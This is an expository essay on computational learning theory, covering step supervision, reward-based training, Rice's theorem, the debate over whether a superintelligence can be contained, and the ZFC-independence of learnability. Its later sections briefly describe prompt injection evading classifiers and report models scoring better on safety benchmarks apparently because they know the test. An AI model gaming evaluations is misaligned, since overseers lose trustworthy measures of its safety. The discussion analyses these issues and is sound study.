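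According to *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026), no one can yet prove that learning is NP-hard when the learner has plenty of data and may output any predictor. The paper restricts the predictor instead of the number of examples. The learner's target is a formula of size n built from AND and OR without NOT. The learner may output a much larger circuit, of size close to n^(log n), but that circuit must also avoid NOT. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, learning still takes time n raised to a multiple of log n. A learner that may use NOT could conceivably be faster.

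Finding a function that fits the data is an NP search problem, so Leonard Pitt and Valiant observed in the 1980s that if RP = NP, fast learners need only about as many examples as the VC dimension requires. This holds for every class whose functions an efficient algorithm could list with the help of a solver for NP problems, which includes almost all the classes that researchers commonly study. The SAT-based result proves the converse. If RP ≠ NP, there is a class of this kind with VC dimension 1 that no fast learner can learn from any fixed number of examples. So RP = NP if and only if fast learners can always learn these classes from close to the minimum amount of data. The equivalence leaves open what fast learners can do with plenty of data.

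### Who produces the labels

In the SAT-based problem, every label for φ is a bit of its encoded solution, so whoever labels the examples must already have solved φ. The learner avoids that computation only because the labeler has done it. In their work on samplability, Blanc and colleagues similarly point out that if nobody can generate the inputs efficiently, the whole process is slow however fast the learner is. It seems reasonable to count the time needed to compute the labels too. The 9,200 examples also contain no information about the solution to any other formula.

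Learning to solve formulas in general would require many different formulas labeled with their answers, and finding those answers with a solver takes a lot of computation. A faster method is to generate each formula together with its label, but Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that this method misses some formulas if NP ≠ coNP. If an efficient generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula with a correct label, the random bits it used to produce a formula would be a short, easily checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. NP ≠ coNP implies that some unsatisfiable formulas have no such proof, so the generator must miss them.

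Yehuda and colleagues also tested a common shortcut on the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one database query's results always include another's. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a solver, then made 99 more from each by rewriting it in ways that keep the answer the same. After 15 million training samples, their recurrent networks reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs produced in the same way. Accuracy was lower on a complete set of about 537 million small pairs, where always answering no would score above 90%, and lower still on large pairs with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

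The experiment is good evidence that a test set can be misleading when it comes from the same generator as the training set. The theorem is less discouraging than it may sound, because it doesn't show how many problems a generator misses. The problems a generator produces belong to a class that is easier than NP in theory but includes problems such as factoring, which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

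Data can even supply facts that no algorithm can compute. Let the label of an n-bit input be its first bit if the n-th program on a list halts, and the opposite of its first bit if it doesn't. No algorithm can produce these labels for every n, but a learner given one labelled example of length n can tell whether the n-th program halts, and so can label every other n-bit input. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) describes a problem like this, in which one example per input length is enough.

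Labels that are easy to produce don't necessarily help a learner. Anyone with the key to a pseudorandom function can quickly label millions of inputs, but a fast learner needs the key itself, not the labels. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves more generally, without relying on cryptography, that help limited to labelled examples is strictly weaker than help of the same order of length that can take any form.

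The earlier construction by Decatur and colleagues combines a pseudorandom function with examples that gradually reveal its key. On some inputs the label is a value of the function, and on a few others it is a bit of the encoded key. A learner with unlimited time can find the key from the function's values, but a fast learner must wait for the rare key bits. If one input in 1,000 reveals a key bit, collecting 300 of them takes about 300,000 examples, compared with the 9,300 that are enough in principle for a 128-bit key. The encoding also includes random bits, so that a small part of it reveals nothing. The simplest such scheme encodes a bit b as a coin toss r and the sum r + b, which look random separately but together give b.

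Wrong labels can widen this gap. Decatur and colleagues constructed classes in which making a quarter of the labels wrong increases the number of examples needed by only a constant factor for a learner with unlimited time, but by an arbitrarily large polynomial factor for a fast learner. Such gaps also occur in simpler classes. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (Servedio, 1999) presents a class of decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test one variable. A learner with unlimited time can learn this class from a constant number of examples, but under a standard cryptographic assumption every fast learner needs almost n.

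## Whether showing intermediate steps removes the difficulty

So far, every training example has consisted of an input and its label. A teacher who knows how to compute the label from the input can also write out the intermediate results. Training only on inputs and final answers is *answer-only supervision*, and training on examples that also show every intermediate result is *step supervision*. For some problems, most clearly parity, step supervision reduces learning time from exponential to polynomial.

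### A hidden parity

Suppose each input consists of 100 random bits, and someone has secretly chosen 10 of the 100 positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ choices of positions. A wrong choice predicts the label correctly on half of all inputs, so 54 examples are almost certain to rule out every wrong choice, but checking the choices one by one would take far too long.

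Suppose each example also includes the running parity, which is the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all ten. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 gives the running parity 1, 0, 1. The first value always equals one of the 100 input bits, so the learner only has to find the position that matches it on every example. Each later value equals the previous one plus one more input bit (counting 1 + 1 as 0), so the learner again has at most 100 positions to try. There are fewer than 1,000 candidates in total, and with 20 examples the chance that at least one wrong candidate fits all of them is about 1 in 1,000.

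The difference is just as large for gradient descent. To see why, we can write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the parity is the product of the secret bits.

1. For any weight in the network, the gradient of the squared error is twice the average of g(x)·(f(x) − y(x)). Here f(x) is the network's output, y(x) is the label, and g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with the weight.
2. Only one part of this, the average of g(x)·y(x), depends on the secret positions.
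3. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages to zero. In geometric terms they are at right angles, like the axes of a graph, and the average of g(x)·y(x) measures how far g points along one of these axes.
4. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these averages, added up over all possible parities, can't exceed the average of g(x)². With 1.7 × 10¹³ parities to share this total, the average for a typical parity is at most about one four-millionth of the size of g.

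An average over m random examples has a sampling error of roughly 1/√m, so detecting a signal this small takes something like 10¹³ examples. With fewer, the gradient looks almost the same whichever positions are secret. With the running parity, the first target is a single input bit. Its product with the correct bit averages to 1 and its product with any other bit averages to 0, so the signal is as strong as possible. The signal is equally strong at each later step, where the target is multiplied by the product of the previous value and one input bit.

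However, this argument covers only methods that learn from averages. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the secret positions from the answers alone. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position is secret and 0 if it isn't, so every example is a linear equation in 100 unknowns. About 110 random examples almost always determine all the unknowns, and solving the equations takes around a million operations.

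Elimination works by adding equations together, so it needs perfect labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is wrong almost exactly half the time, which is about as good as guessing. Nobody knows a fast method for learning noisy parities in general, and some encryption schemes rely on this difficulty. Results on noiseless parity are therefore good evidence about gradient descent but not about learning in general.

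### From parity to general computation

The idea that intermediate results make learning easier goes back to Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan in 1988. In 2022, Wies and colleagues showed that worked steps let models that produce one token (a unit of text, such as a word or a symbol) at a time learn some problems in polynomial time that would otherwise take exponential time. In 2023, Eran Malach proved that even very simple next-token predictors can learn any efficient computation, given its trace, the full list of intermediate results. His construction uses a separate predictor for each step, so the number of examples needed grows with the length of the trace.

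A language model uses the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their framework, one fixed rule reads the bits so far and appends a new bit at each step. After T steps, the last bit is the answer. Their main example is a single threshold unit that reads the last d bits.

Suppose the unit reads two bits. It outputs 1 if w₁ times the older bit plus w₂ times the newer bit plus b is at least 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. If the input is 1, 0 and the trace is 1, 0, 1, each new bit gives an inequality:

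- The pair 1, 0 produced a 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- The pair 0, 1 produced a 0, so w₂ + b < 0.
- The pair 1, 0 produced a 1 again, which adds nothing new.

The values w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = −½ satisfy both inequalities. In general, m traces of length T give mT linear inequalities, and linear programming solves them in polynomial time. If the data include only the final 1, they don't show which pairs the unit read along the way, so the learner can't write down the inequalities. Each example has up to 2^(T−1) possible settings of the hidden bits.

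Joshi and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner of any form can succeed from answers alone, without the hidden bits. Their proof uses the fact that a repeated threshold unit can imitate a shallow circuit of threshold units, and such circuits can compute decryption functions. The construction is limited because the window d it requires grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

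*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* removes this exponential growth. The unit's weight on an earlier bit depends only on how far back the bit is, so connections in the circuit that span the same distance must share a weight. To avoid this, the construction places the circuit's results at positions whose differences are all distinct, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7, and fills the gaps with zeros. The trace for a circuit with s units is then only about s² bits long, however deep the circuit is. The earlier hardness result for learning from answers alone then follows from the existence of one-way functions, but complete traces of any polynomial-time computation are enough to train a single threshold unit efficiently.

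### How many examples the steps save

Intermediate steps can also reduce the number of examples needed, though this reduction varies much more. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that when examples include complete traces, the number needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the trace length T, provided the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. An earlier bound by Joshi and colleagues grew with log T. When examples show only final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at nearly any rate in between, depending on the class.

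Proportional growth already occurs in a class with VC dimension 1. Each rule has a secret sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule appends the next bit of the sequence, and otherwise it appends 0. Suppose T = 5, so that the answer is the fifth bit appended, and the sequence begins 0000010110. The answer for a single 0 is the sixth bit of the sequence, which is 1. The answers for two, three, four and five 0s are the seventh to tenth bits, which are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Other sequences could give these five inputs any other combination of answers, so knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the rest. But the trace that starts from five 0s is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which contains all five answers.

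For repeated threshold units, the reduction in examples is smaller. Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of examples needed with traces grows in proportion to d. Without traces, about d² examples are enough, whatever the length of the trace, and it isn't known whether the number needed must grow faster than in proportion to d. For this class, then, intermediate steps help mostly by reducing computation, since a learner with unlimited time could learn from a moderate number of answers alone.

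Hanneke and colleagues left a gap between their general bound for traces and the best possible one. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Zhiyuan Li has since found the optimal bound.

### Correct steps from different sources

All these positive results assume that one rule produced every trace. Real collections of worked solutions come from textbooks, online forums and other models, and two correct solutions to the same problem may have little in common. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* proves that mixing just two sources can make learning as hard as it is without intermediate steps, even when every step is correct and the learner knows which source wrote each trace.

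For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the answer is 1 for 3–5 and 8–10 and 0 otherwise. Source A checks whether the number is in 3–5 and whether it is in 8–10, and gives 1 if either is true. Source B checks whether the number is outside 1–2 and whether it is outside 6–7, and gives 1 if both are true.

| Input | Answer | Steps from source A | Steps from source B |
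|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Either source alone gives useful information, as when source A's steps distinguish 4 from 9, which lie in different ranges. But if source A contributes only the examples with answer 0, and source B only those with answer 1, the steps are always 0, 0 or 1, 1, and anyone who knew the answer could have written them. In the full proof, a secret key determines the ranges, and the answer is a decrypted bit. If a fast learner could use these steps, an eavesdropper could produce the same steps from the answers and use the learner to break the encryption.

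This works only because the choice of source depends on something hard to predict from the input. If a learner can tell from a new question which source would have handled it, it can train one predictor per source and use the right one. If it can't tell, it can still run both predictors and return two traces, one of which is very likely to be correct, but it won't know which.

Choosing the source at random for each example doesn't remove the difficulty if the traces are unlabelled. Suppose source A′ asks source A's questions in the opposite order. In a random mixture of the two, the steps for answer 0 are always 0, 0, and those for answer 1 are 1, 0 or 0, 1 with equal probability. Anyone who knows the answer could again produce the steps, this time by tossing a coin when the answer is 1. The general proof needs a number of sources that grows slowly with the size of the problem, and it is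 not known whether two are enough. A fairly small set of traces from any one source would make learning easy, but the proof implies that no fast method can always pick out such a set.

A learner that can request steps avoids both problems. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* describes a boosting algorithm that starts with a large set of answers. In each round, it asks a single source for steps on a small batch of examples, mostly ones that its earlier predictors got wrong, and fits a new predictor to them. An adversary may choose a different source each round, but the source has to explain whatever examples the learner picks, so it can't contribute only where its steps are uninformative. The number of examples explained per round doesn't depend on the target error rate ε, and the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε).

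These results are about the worst case, and the harmful mixtures are artificial. In practice, models do learn from mixed collections such as MathInstruct, which combines 13 sets of solutions, some in ordinary language and others as computer programs. But the results may help explain why developers put effort into giving solutions a uniform format as well as checking that they are correct.

### Learning from rewards for correct answers

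Developers can also have the model write its own steps. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores only the final answers, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Training rewards a correct answer even if some steps were wrong, so it isn't obvious that the model learns to reason correctly.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed a simplified model that already has a set of basic operations and only has to learn which one to use at each step. They define the *task-advantage ratio* of an operation at a given step as

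ρ = P(success if the model chooses the operation) / P(success if it doesn't)

On average, training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. The size of the change also depends on how often the model already chooses the operation.

For parity, the ratio ρ is almost exactly 1. Suppose the secret set may have any size, and the model reads 100 bits in turn, including or skipping each with equal probability at the start of training. If even one choice is wrong, the final answer is right only half the time. A correct choice at one step therefore helps only if the other 99 are also correct, which has probability 1/2⁹⁹. The chance of success is ½ after a wrong choice and ½·(1 + 1/2⁹⁹) after a correct one, so ρ exceeds 1 by 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Rewarding the final answer leaves the learner with the same difficulty that gradient descent had without the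 steps.

Many other problems are easier to learn. Suppose each wrong choice halves the chance of success, whatever the other choices are. Then ρ is 2 for the correct operation at every step, however long the solution is. Barzilai and colleagues prove that if the ratio for the correct operation stays above 1 by a fixed margin, and the ratios for all the others stay below 1, the number of training rounds needed grows only a little faster than the square of the solution's length. More rounds are needed when the correct operations start out less likely. They argue that ordinary reasoning problems usually meet these conditions, because a wrong step normally makes a correct answer less likely. That seems reasonable for problems like long addition, but they didn't measure the ratio in a real language model.

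The starting model can also determine whether training succeeds at all. In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, writing 2, 2 is correct only when the prompt is 1, and all other pairs are wrong. Let p be the initial probability of writing 1 at each step. The model succeeds with probability p if it writes 1 first and (1 − p)/2 if it writes 2 first. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p > 1/3. With a lower p, training makes 2, 2 increasingly likely, and accuracy settles at 50%, even though always writing 1, 1 would be perfect.

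The choice of training problems also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two chains of n points each. The model receives a starting point and all the links in jumbled order, and must name the last point in the starting point's chain. It can find that point by following the links one at a time. At first it has only a slight tendency to move forwards and often jumps to the other chain.

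If enough of the training problems start within a few links of the end, a simple transformer learns to follow the chain in training time proportional to n², and it then also succeeds from distant starting points. The proof also requires the remaining problems to be sufficiently hard, but the experiments suggest this isn't necessary. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes for a time exponential in n. This is because an untrained model almost always makes a long jump before it reaches an end, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward is close to random whatever the model does at any single step.

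Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, on systems of arithmetic equations. They graded the problems by how much reasoning each required and tested the model on level 15 problems.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems. A separate comparison suggests that the improvement came from the easy problems themselves, not just from the greater variety. However, training on only very easy problems failed. The results agree with the theory in direction, but the theorem describes training that makes no progress at all, which doesn't match a model that gets 52.9% right.

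### Who pays for the steps

A teacher must already know the secret positions to write out the running parity. Similarly, someone with a decryption key can write out every step of a decryption, and a learner could then copy the procedure, but an eavesdropper without the key can't produce the steps. Step supervision is therefore compatible with cryptographic hardness. Someone has to do the search before training, as with the labels in the SAT-based problem.

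An image experiment in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* shows this division of labour. A conventional network first trained on 45,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and reached 72.15% accuracy on new ones. A single repeated ReLU unit then trained in about five minutes on 4,000 traces listing the values of the network's internal units. It reached 72.11% accuracy and agreed with the network on more than 99% of the test images. The unit learned quickly because training the larger network had already determined which intermediate values were useful.

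The effort needed to produce the steps depends on the task. Long addition takes almost none, because a computer can run the known procedure and record each line. For a mathematical proof, somebody has to find the argument first, and published proofs often leave out steps that readers can fill in. The theorems on step supervision require complete traces, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* lists learning from traces with missing steps as an open problem.

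For some tasks, people can easily produce answers but not the steps that lead to them. For example, anyone can create a factoring problem with a known answer by multiplying two large primes, but this doesn't provide a series of easy steps from the product back to the primes. A trace that begins with one of the primes would be correct, but predicting that prime's first few digits would be as hard as factoring the number.

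A learner can reduce the number of traces it needs by choosing its questions well. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* reports that, with a single fixed teacher, such a learner needs a number of traces that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). A learner that can't adapt its choices may need a number proportional to 1/ε.

With verifiable rewards, nobody has to write the steps, but the model needs enough successful attempts to learn from. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, which is practical for training. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. On familiar problems, language models usually start closer to the 90% case because they have already trained on large amounts of text, including worked solutions. The people who wrote those solutions therefore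 did much of the work of producing the steps.

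## The case that no procedure can check every learned program

Tests cover only some of the inputs a trained program may receive, but a developer may want a guarantee about all of them, for example that the program never outputs a certain word. In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly answer questions of this kind for every program. His proof applies to checking algorithms of any size or running time, so a more complex checker doesn't help.

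### Rice's theorem

Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, they either give the same output or both run forever. A property of programs is *semantic* if, whenever two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

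The property "never outputs the word X, whatever the input" is non-trivial, because a program that loops forever has it and a program that prints X doesn't. A checker that decided this property would also solve the halting problem.

1. Take any program M and any input w. The aim is to find out whether M halts on w.
2. Write a new program T that ignores its own input, runs M on w without showing M's output, and then outputs X.
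3. If M halts on w, T gets to its last line and outputs X. If M runs forever on w, T never outputs anything.
4. Give the text of T to C. If C answers that T never outputs X, then M doesn't halt on w. Otherwise M does.

Writing T only requires adding a few lines around the text of M, and nobody has to run T. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

The proof for any other non-trivial semantic property is nearly the same. Either the program that loops forever on every input has the property and some program B lacks it, or the reverse. Let T run M on w and then run B on T's own input. T computes the same function as B if M halts on w, and the same function as the looping program otherwise. A checker for the property would therefore reveal whether M halts on w.

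Even a checker C that only determines whether a program ever outputs one forbidden word, X, would have to be extremely powerful. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can go through the even numbers and output X if it finds a counterexample. C would settle the conjecture from that program's code alone.

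### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-then instruction, which a checker can determine by reading the program. It also doesn't apply to running time. A program that prints 4 immediately and one that prints 4 after a year compute the same function, so "finishes within a second" isn't a semantic property.

Questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps are decidable, as is the question of whether it halts within that number. This is true even when the question covers every possible input, because a program that reads one symbol per step can read at most t symbols in t steps, which leaves finitely many cases to run. There can still be far too many cases to run in practice, since binary inputs and t = 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

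Without a step limit, a search can still confirm that a program breaks the rule by outputting X on some input. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on until the program outputs X. If the program never does, the search never ends, so it cannot confirm that the program keeps the rule, which would be more useful for safety.

A checker may also avoid the theorem by being overcautious. It could accept only programs with no instruction that can print the letter X. It would never accept a bad program, but it would reject many harmless ones. Alternatively, a filter could delete X from the program's output, so that nobody has to decide anything about the program itself. But a filter only works if it can recognise what it should block, and harm is much harder to recognise than a letter. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker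 plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's finding that classifiers for prompt injection did little better than chance on attacks that manipulate the context.

The theorem also requires the checker to work for every program, and a checker that works for most programs can be easy to build. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* considers Turing machines whose tape has a left end. A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n rules, each leading to one of the n states or to a halt. If the rules are chosen at random, the probability that none leads to a halt is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. These machines never halt, and a checker can identify them by reading their rules. In most of the other machines, the head soon runs off the left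 end of the tape. For large n, a fast algorithm can therefore settle more than 99% of all n-state machines. However, random machines have little in common with useful software, so this is weak evidence about programs that people write or train.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Its argument has five parts.

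1. The machine is a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output.
2. A containment procedure must block R whenever running it on D would harm humans, and must allow it otherwise. It therefore has to decide in advance whether R will do harm.
3. There is an operation, HarmHumans, that harms humans and takes a finite time.
4. For any Turing machine T and input I, one can write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out HarmHumans. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide harm for every program and input.
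5. A superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine, and the state of the world may contain any input for one. Deciding whether the superintelligence will do harm is therefore also impossible.

The central mathematical argument is sound. It is the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm as the property to be decided. The claims about containment and superintelligence are more doubtful.

Containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it must stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. In practice, a procedure could have a time limit and block every action that it can't prove harmless in time. This would contain the machine but would also block some harmless actions, perhaps a great many. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods remain possible, and conclude that the error rate can be arbitrarily small but not zero. One of them, Iyad Rahwan, said in the Max Planck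 Society press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable", a stronger claim that the theorem doesn't support.

The ability to simulate every Turing machine isn't enough for the conclusion either. For example, a program could run any Turing machine on request and, if the machine halts, report the number of steps in digits. We could easily tell from its text that it never outputs the word X. For harm to be undecidable, R must also do harm whenever a simulation ends, whichever simulation the input describes. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R's programming language includes HarmHumans, but this doesn't imply that R ever runs it.

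They reject restricted programs as a solution because a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language and take the whole state of the world as input. But people routinely write predictable programs in Turing-complete languages.

### Particular programs

A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write code in a form that is easier to check, and can design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had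 quoted Turing's remark that a person with pencil and paper is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people nevertheless choose what to compute for reasons, so we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle.

In one respect this reply is stronger than CSER makes it. A single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct algorithm for it. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, gives the same argument for any finite list of questions. So whether one particular trained program ever outputs X is always decidable. But this doesn't help a developer, who doesn't know which of the two algorithms is correct and needs a proof.

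If the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, prove only true statements about programs, then there is at least one program for which they can't settle whether it ever outputs X. These axioms are a short list of assumptions about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of their results. Poonen (2012) explains in *Undecidable problems* how an undecidable problem leads to questions that such axioms can't settle. A computer can list all proofs from the axioms one by one. If every program had a proof either that it outputs X or that it never does, a computer could decide the property by going through the list until one of the two proofs turned up, which Rice's theorem rules out.

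One such program searches through all proofs from ZFC and outputs X if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program never outputs X, but ZFC cannot prove that it never does, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The program is contrived, and there is no evidence that training produces anything like it.

The argument against checking is strongest for programs produced by training, which nobody wrote to be checked. CSER's advice to write transparent code does not directly apply to them. An engineer who writes a sorting program knows what each line is for, and a proof that the program works usually follows those reasons. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network one by one, so there are no such reasons to follow. A proof that the network works may exist, but Pythagoras' theorem is a poor guide to how hard it would be to find, and Goldbach's conjecture, which remains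 unproven, might be a better one.

A developer also needs a method that works on whatever program training produces, not just on one that somebody has already studied. The method must therefore again cover a whole family of programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't automatically apply to that family. Applying it would require turning every program M and input w into training data from which the learner reliably produces the corresponding program T. Something like this may be possible with artificial data, since complete traces can teach even a single repeated threshold unit any efficient computation, but nobody has shown it for ordinary data and training. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that always stops after a fixed number of steps on inputs of limited length.

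Training can also make an imperfect checker less reliable. Suppose a checker passes every harmless program and one in 1,000 harmful programs. If only one candidate in 1,000 is harmless and a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, about half of the programs that pass will be harmful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a related result from 2026, in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Their better scores may partly reflect knowledge of the test.

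CSER's point about subroutines is stronger, because an AI agent that writes and runs its own code executes programs that nobody chose in advance. However, the agent's developer can limit how long those programs run and what they can access.

CSER's reply defeats the claim that ensuring the safety of an advanced AI is mathematically impossible. It gives little reason to think that anyone can check a large trained program in practice, and CSER itself says that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk. Later versions of the impossibility argument have the same gap. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable. The theorem does rule out a procedure that works for every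 such system, but it doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular one.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes more modestly that Rice's theorem, the containment argument and similar results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Even this is slightly too strong, because a proof about a particular program does guarantee the property it proves.

### Whether a learner will ever fit its data

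The outcome of training can also be undecidable. Sehra, Flores and Montañez proved in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms* that no algorithm can decide, for every learning algorithm and data set, whether the learning algorithm will underfit the data even with unlimited training time. Bashir and colleagues had already proved a similar result for overfitting.

A model underfits, by their definition, if it captures less information than the data contain. For a model g and data set d, the captured information is

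log₂( p(g | d) / p(g) )

where p(g | d) is the probability that the algorithm produces g from d, and p(g) is the average of this probability over all possible data sets. The information in the data is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right label for every input, or the length of the raw data if that is less. The proof again starts from a program M and an input w.

1. Toss a coin five times to make a data set with one example, consisting of four input bits and a label. The input might be 0011 and the label 1. There are 32 equally likely data sets, and each contains at most 5 bits of information.
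2. Build a learning algorithm whose initial model outputs 0 on every input. This model is the same for all data sets, so both probabilities are 1 and it captures log₂ 1 = 0 bits. It underfits.
3. The algorithm then runs M on w.
4. If M halts, the algorithm switches to a model that gives the correct label on the training input and the opposite label on the other 15 inputs. Each data set leads to a different model, so p(g | d) = 1 and p(g) = 1/32. The model captures log₂ 32 = 5 bits and no longer underfits.
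5. If M runs forever, the first model never changes. The algorithm therefore underfits forever exactly when M doesn't halt on w.

All of the difficulty comes from M, which has nothing to do with the data. No sensible learning algorithm would wait for an unrelated program to finish before learning. The theorem rules out a universal test for hopeless training runs but doesn't show that ordinary runs are hard to judge. For example, a proof guarantees that gradient descent will fit the data for the very wide networks that Du and colleagues studied. Sehra and colleagues say that exact tests may exist for special classes, such as learning algorithms of fixed capacity, and that one may be able to bound the probability of underfitting.

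### Learnability and the axioms of mathematics

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, showed that the axioms can neither prove nor refute that a certain problem is learnable. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls such statements "independent" and keeps "undecidable" for questions that no Turing machine can answer. Sehra and colleagues cite the 2017 result as a proof that learnability is undecidable, without this distinction. Its 2019 journal title, *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*, probably added to the confusion.

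In this problem, a learner sees random points between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution that puts all its probability on a list of points, which may be infinite. The learner must output a finite set of points that contains nearly all the probability.

Whether this is possible depends on a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, Alice can send just the largest one, say 7, and Bob names 0 to 7. This strategy fails for points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive number.

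Two points are enough if the *continuum hypothesis* is true. It states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The real numbers can then be put in an unusual order where each number's predecessors can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, whether or not the list ends. The list need not follow the unusual order. Alice sends whichever of her points is last in the unusual order, along with whichever of her other points comes latest in that point's list. Bob names both points and everything that comes before the second point in the list.

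A winning strategy also gives a learner that outputs every point Bob would name for any one or two of the sample points. Suppose there are 200 random points and the learner sees all but one. It can miss the hidden point only if that point is one of the two Alice would have sent given all 200. The learner therefore misses, on average, at most 2/200, or 1%, of the probability.

In general, Alice needs to send more points when the real numbers form a larger infinity. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers and ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on for the next larger sizes. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved that Alice needs at most k points exactly when the set is smaller than ℵₖ. The problem is therefore learnable exactly when the set of real numbers is smaller than ℵ_ω, the first size above ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, and ZFC doesn't settle whether it is.

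Unlike the halting problem, this is a single question, and it has nothing to do with computation, since the learner may be any mathematical function, including one that no program could compute. The result doesn't affect numbers as computers store them, because there are only finitely many at a fixed precision and the learner could output all of them. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues say that the case may not arise in practice.

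Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) found another case in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. In their problem, the learner sees only positive examples, may not use randomness and must output a function from the target's class. They stress that this independence is very different from the undecidability of the halting problem. They also prove from the standard axioms that if the possible inputs form a finite or countable set, as all digital texts and images do, such a learner exists exactly when the class meets three combinatorial conditions, including finite VC dimension.

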